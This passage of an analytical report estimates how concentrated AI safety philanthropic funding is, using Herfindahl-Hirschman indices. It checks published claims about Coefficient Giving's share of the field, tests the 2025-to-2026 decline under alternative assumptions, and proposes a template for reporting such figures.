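Qu tested the objection with tax returns from 22,612 nonprofits that had usable data for every year from 1998 to 2003. The test covered five sources of income: contributions and grants, special events, securities, savings and rental property. For each source, Qu estimated the return per dollar spent or invested, how much that return varied, and how closely it moved with the returns on the others. Qu then found the mixes of sources with the lowest risk at each level of return and calculated their HHIs.

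The HHI was an unreliable guide to risk. For arts and culture organizations, three revenue mixes with an HHI of about 0.8 had risk levels of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.67. The mix with a risk of 0.04 relied heavily on special events, so it would look dangerous judged by concentration alone. At higher levels of risk, however, the HHI and risk did rise together.

Some apparently different sources also moved together. For arts organizations, the returns on contributions and on securities had a correlation of 0.96. An arts charity that added a stock portfolio to its donations would have had a lower HHI but very little extra protection.

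Qu's estimates are too shaky for a nonprofit to rely on when choosing its sources of income. Each correlation rests on only six yearly averages, from a period that included the dot-com crash, and Qu acknowledges that this may be too few. Qu also leaves out fees for services, a major source of income for many nonprofits, and assumes that each extra dollar spent on fundraising brings in as much as the average dollar. It would bring in less if the easiest donors to persuade give first, as they probably do. The mathematical objection to the HHI doesn't depend on these estimates.

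An analyst of AI safety funding would have even less data. Most of the funders in Manifund's table have only one or two years of figures, and a correlation between two funders over two years is always 1 or −1 unless one funder's figure is the same in both years. Asking what each donor's wealth consists of would probably be more informative than estimating correlations from past giving.

### Applying the findings to a field

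Revenue researchers reached different conclusions from the same tax returns because they grouped revenue sources differently. A table of AI safety funders has the same weakness, so it makes sense to calculate the index with more than one grouping, as Chikoto and colleagues did, and check whether the conclusion holds. The AI safety HHI still falls from 2025 to 2026 when funders are grouped by exposure to AI companies, but the fall is less than half as large.

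The research also gives some reason not to assume that concentrated income is harmful, because the studies of growth show that organizations can do well on one *type* of income. Resolution, which has a single initial funder, may similarly be able to hire faster than it could with ten smaller grants and ten sets of reports. This is only an analogy, because a charity funded only by donations may have thousands of donors, and none of the studies tested what happens when all the donations come from one person.

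A field and the organizations in it can have different HHIs. Suppose four funders each give $25 million to a field of four research groups. If each funder supports a different group, the field's HHI is 0.25 but each group's HHI is 1. If each funder divides its money equally among the groups, each group's HHI is also 0.25.

The field's index sets a minimum for how dependent its organizations are on average, because their average HHI, weighted by the amount each receives, can't be lower than the field's. Each funder's share of the field is the weighted average of its shares of the organizations' grant income, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

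For AI safety in 2025, this means the average grantee's HHI was at least 0.541 and possibly as high as 1, counting only money from the funders in the table. Income from fees, governments or unlisted donors would make some groups less dependent than this suggests.

The field's HHI can therefore fall without any existing organization becoming more financially secure. If the OpenAI Foundation spends its whole $250 million on new groups that nobody else supports, the HHI will fall as forecast, but Coefficient's grantees will depend on Coefficient as much as before.

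### Aid donors as a closer precedent

Research on foreign aid is a closer match in one respect, because it calculates shares for named donors. Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman (2007) measured the fragmentation of each recipient country's aid as 1 minus the HHI of its donors' shares, as in Rae's index for political parties. A higher score means more fragmented aid. On the same scale, AI safety funding scores 0.46 for 2025 and 0.67 for the 2026 forecast.

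Knack and Rahman worried that a country could have too many aid donors, whereas the usual worry about AI safety is that it has too few. A donor that gives a small share of a country's aid has little stake in how well the government works, so it may hire away capable officials to run its own projects. Using data from 1982 to 2001, Knack and Rahman found that the quality of government administration tended to decline where aid was more fragmented.

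AI safety funders don't hire officials away from a government, but they can compete for the same few experienced people. Each new funder may also require another application and another set of reports. A low HHI could therefore come with drawbacks that the index doesn't measure. The comparison is limited because research nonprofits don't coordinate services for a whole country, as a government does.

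The aid researchers' method would be more useful to AI safety than their conclusion. Trace records both the funders and recipients of individual grants, so someone could calculate an HHI for each organization's funders and see which organizations depend on a single source. The figures would be incomplete for groups supported by AISTOF, because Trace has few of AISTOF's individual grants.

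## Checking published claims and reporting a figure

Published estimates of how far AI safety depends on its largest funder range from about 30 to 80 percent, but they are percentages of different things. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter, gives Coefficient Giving and its main donor "roughly 30 to 40 percent" of the field's funding. A 2024 forum post describes organizations that receive "often 80%" of their money from Good Ventures. The Manifund table gives Coefficient 72 percent for 2025.

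| | "30 to 40 percent" | "Often 80%" | 72 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | $336 million in AI safety grants | Good Ventures' grants to one organization | $409 million on two Coefficient fund lists |
| Denominator | "All tracked funding", with no total | All of that organization's funding | $566.2 million from eight funders |
| Period | Since 2017, but the data end by 2024 | Not stated | Calendar year 2025 |
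| Unit | Grantmaker and its main donor together | Donor | Grantmaker |
| Does it follow from its source? | No | The post gives no data | Yes, for the eight funders |

### The claim of 30 to 40 percent

If $336 million is 30 to 40 percent of the total, the total is between $840 million and $1.12 billion. The newsletter gives no source for such a total.

The $336 million almost certainly comes from an overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, which gives the same amount for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017. The overview also estimates that FTX's Future Fund gave the field about $32 million between February and August 2022. The newsletter gives $32 million too, but as a yearly amount.

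The overview doesn't support the percentage, though. It lists about $53 million for AI safety from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Those two, FTX ($32 million) and Open Philanthropy gave $431 million in total, 78 percent of it from Open Philanthropy.

Two other calculations from the same overview do give figures between 30 and 40 percent. One adds a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 31 percent. The overview leaves this donation out of its chart.

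The other calculation uses a single year and counts more sources of funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, SFF about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. The overview's estimates for companies, universities, government and individual donors raise the total to $125–145 million, depending on whether one includes two $10 million programs that companies announced late that year. Open Philanthropy's share is 32 to 37 percent of that total. This fits the newsletter's phrase "from any source", but it is based on the $46 million given in 2023, so it can't describe the $336 million given since 2017.

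The newsletter's own figures also suggest a higher share. It lists $150 million from SFF and $198 million from Longview. Adding those and the FTX money to Coefficient's $336 million gives $716 million, and Coefficient's share of that is 47 percent. This is only a rough check, because the amounts cover different periods and may overlap.

Later in the same piece, the newsletter describes the $336 million as Coefficient's giving "across all causes since 2011". It then says that a pledge by Anthropic's founders, which it values at up to $37.8 billion, is roughly seven times that amount. The pledge is about 112 times $336 million. A ratio of seven would fit a total of $5.4 billion, which is close to what Tuna and Moskovitz say they have given to all causes. The author probably made the comparison with the right total and then printed the wrong one.

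Even a correct share for the years to 2024 would be a poor guide to the field now, because Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025 alone, more than the overview records for all earlier years combined.

### The claim of 80 percent

The 80 percent figure in the 2024 post comes from someone who had just helped recommend grants for SFF, so it is probably an informed impression of applicants' budgets. It applies only to organizations that Good Ventures is willing to fund, and we can't tell from "often" how many of them it covers.

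Other organizations depend much less on Open Philanthropy. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the Center for AI Safety received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. METR, which tests AI models before their release, deliberately looked for other donors.

When a field includes organizations that a donor doesn't fund, the donor's share of the field's funding is lower than its share of its grantees' combined budgets. Suppose the organizations that Good Ventures funds receive 70 percent of the field's money, and Good Ventures provides 80 percent of each one's budget. Its share of the field's funding is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, so quoting 80 percent would overstate the field's dependence on it.

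The post separately claims that more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding comes from Good Ventures. Its guess is that groups Good Ventures won't fund could reach only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic money. That implies a share of about 75 percent for Good Ventures, so the post's field-wide figure largely agrees with the table, which puts Coefficient at 72 percent a year later.

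### What the 72 percent leaves out

The 72 percent figure is calculated correctly, but "72 percent of AI safety funding" is too broad a description, because the denominator includes only eight funders, all of them philanthropic.

Nobody appears to have a comparable total for 2025 that includes companies, universities and governments. The overview estimated that four AI companies were spending about $32 million a year on safety. This figure is the size of their safety teams multiplied by roughly twice a typical salary. The overview also cites an argument that universities contribute about as much as effective altruist funders, although its own figure for universities is far lower.

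Coefficient's share would have fallen to 35 percent in 2025 only if these other sources had spent about $600 million. That is possible because AI companies have grown so much since 2023. The newsletter's percentage could therefore be about right for all spending on AI safety in 2025, even though its calculation fails.

For most questions about dependence, the narrower denominator is still better, because a nonprofit that loses its grant from Coefficient can't usually replace it with the salary budget of an AI company's safety team.

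### The OpenAI Foundation's missing list

The largest reason the HHI falls from 2025 to 2026 is the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation would share the grants behind that estimate, worth more than $130 million, "publicly soon".

The list was still missing on 1 November, and a few days later the OpenAI Foundation's news page had no headline about it. The foundation publishes lists for other programs. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits working in areas such as local journalism and community services.

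News reports from early December add only a larger total. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those sums cover all its programs.

Much of the $130 million may also fall outside AI safety research, because AI model safety is only one of the four areas Zaremba lists for the program. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes the post as a "founding grantmaker", so the part of the program closest to AI safety research was probably still small when the advertisement appeared.

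The next table shows the 2026 forecast with different amounts in the foundation's row. The $32.5 million is one area's share if $130 million is split equally among the four areas. The $500 million would mean that half of the $1 billion goes to AI safety, which seems too high.

| OpenAI Foundation in 2026 ($ million) | Coefficient's share | HHI | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0.416 | 2.4 |
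| 32.5 | 61% | 0.400 | 2.5 |
| 130 | 58% | 0.362 | 2.8 |
| 250 (Manifund's estimate) | 54% | 0.330 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 48% | 0.298 | 3.4 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for the foundation is zero, which also needs checking. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations that year. Counting all of it as AI safety funding would lower the 2025 HHI to 0.475. But the number of recipients and the average grant of about $200,000 suggest these were grants from the first round of the community program the foundation launched in 2025, so its AI safety funding that year was probably close to zero.

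### Whether concentration really fell

An analyst can test the fall between the two years by making the assumptions steadily less favorable to it. The first row of this table shows Manifund's figures unchanged, and each later row adds to the changes in the rows above.

| Assumptions | HHI, 2025 | HHI, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 0.541 | 0.330 | −39% |
| Coefficient gave $351 million in 2025 | 0.501 | 0.330 | −34% |
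| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing in 2026 | 0.501 | 0.416 | −17% |
| Astralis gave $30 million in 2025 | 0.449 | 0.416 | −7% |
| In 2026, Macroscopic gives $50 million and Astralis $60 million | 0.449 | 0.461 | +3% |

The HHI still falls if we both use Coefficient's own figure for 2025 and remove the OpenAI Foundation, which are the two most obvious corrections. The fall disappears only if every doubtful number is wrong in the same direction. Even in the last row, $32.5 million from the foundation would lower the 2026 HHI to 0.443, just below the 2025 value.

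Funding probably became less concentrated, but any report that concentration fell by 40 percent should add that this figure assumes $250 million from a foundation that has not published a list of its AI safety grants. If the foundation publishes one, the estimate will be easy to replace.

### Turning uncertain amounts into a range

The simplest range comes from a low case and a high case. For 2025, three amounts matter most:

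- Coefficient's row could be $351 million, $409 million, or $459 million if there are $50 million of unlisted grants.
- Astralis and the Future of Life Institute could add $37 million that the table leaves out.
- Small donors could have given another $50 million that nobody recorded.

The two $50 million figures are guesses. The second is probably too high, since the overview's estimate of AI safety donations from members of Giving What We Can, who promise a tenth of their income to charity, was only about $1 million a year.

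These possibilities give twelve versions of the 2025 HHI:

| Coefficient's row ($ million) | Nothing added | Small donors added | Astralis and the institute added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 351 | 0.501 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.368 |
| 409 | 0.541 | 0.457 | 0.479 | 0.408 |
| 459 | 0.571 | 0.488 | 0.510 | 0.440 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.37 in the low case and 0.57 in the high case, equivalent to 2.7 and 1.8 effective funders. Coefficient's share ranges from 59 to 74 percent.

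The figure from the published table, 0.541, is the second highest of the twelve figures, and the median is 0.47. Most of the known gaps are money from other funders, so filling them lowers the index. A range written as "0.54, plus or minus 0.1" would wrongly suggest that the index is as likely to be above 0.54 as below it.

When several amounts are uncertain, the analyst can use a simulation to estimate a range for the HHI. The analyst chooses a range for each amount, and a computer draws a random value from each range and calculates the HHI. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the analyst reports the interval that contains the middle 90 percent of the results. This avoids giving too much weight to extreme cases in which every error pushes the HHI in the same direction.

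But the result is only as reliable as the chosen ranges, and the errors may not be independent. If small donors are missing from the 2025 table, they are probably missing from the 2026 table too. A simulation of the change between the years should therefore link the two, so that a high value in 2025 usually comes with a high value in 2026. Drawing them separately would exaggerate the uncertainty about the trend. The 2025 table has few weak numbers, so listing the combinations is easier to follow than a simulation, and readers can see which assumption changes the result.

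### A reporting template

A published figure needs enough detail for someone else to recalculate it. For 2025, the filled-in template looks like this:

| Item | AI safety funding, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Source | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, edition of 1 November 2026 |
| Unit | Funders as Manifund lists them, with Coefficient's two funds together |
| Scope | Philanthropic funding, possibly including some work outside AI safety; no company or government spending |
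| Dating rule | Mostly the year of the promise, with multi-year grants in full |
| Top-donor share | 72% (Coefficient Giving) |
| Top-three share | 89% (with Longview and SFF) |
| Effective number of funders | 1.85 (HHI 0.541) |
| Without the largest grant | Top-donor share 71%, effective number 1.92 |
| Range | Top-donor share 59–74%, effective number 1.8–2.7 |
| Missing funders | Astralis, GTR, the Future of Life Institute, Halcyon Futures, small donors |

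The line without the largest grant leaves out Coefficient's $28.7 million for FAR.AI. Anyone using the template should sort the full list of grants to check that none is larger. A larger grant would make little difference here, because removing even a $50 million grant would raise the effective number of funders only to 1.97. For 2026 the same line would show the effect of Resolution's $160 million, which is much larger.

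The list of missing funders should separate those with known amounts from those without. Manifund describes Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organizations, but Halcyon publishes no yearly total. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks this money never materialized, so the template leaves it out. Including the $20 million would lower the HHI to 0.506.

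If there is room for only one sentence, it could read, "Coefficient Giving provided about 72 percent of the $566 million that Manifund recorded from eight AI safety funders in 2025." This identifies the top donor, the denominator, the period and the source, without implying that the figure covers the whole field.

### Which figure to put first

The top-donor share is the most useful figure for a donor deciding where to give, but it should be calculated for the kind of work the donor is considering. The 2024 forum post lists types of organization that Good Ventures had stopped funding or couldn't fund, such as political campaigns. Its author estimated that these groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the latest SFF round. Good Ventures' share of their funding could be zero, and the HHI for that kind of work could be low, because the field's largest donor stays out. A low HHI would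 then indicate a gap that a new donor could fill.

The field's HHI is nearly useless for this decision, because a new donor who gave $1 million in 2025 would have lowered it by only 0.002, whatever the money funded.

A grantee planning for risk should first use its own accounts to calculate what share of next year's expected payments comes from its largest donor and how many months it could operate if that donor stopped paying. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for more than two years at that rate if it could spend all of them.

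Part of the drop may be because accounts record a multi-year grant in its first year, and the filing doesn't name the donors. But Redwood's staff would have learned far more about their job security from its reserves than from any index for the field.

A researcher comparing years should lead with the effective number of funders, because it doubles when each funder is replaced by two half its size, and give the top-donor share beside it. Every year's figures have to use the same rows, scope and dating rule. One decimal place is enough, because the 2025 range is 1.8 to 2.7.
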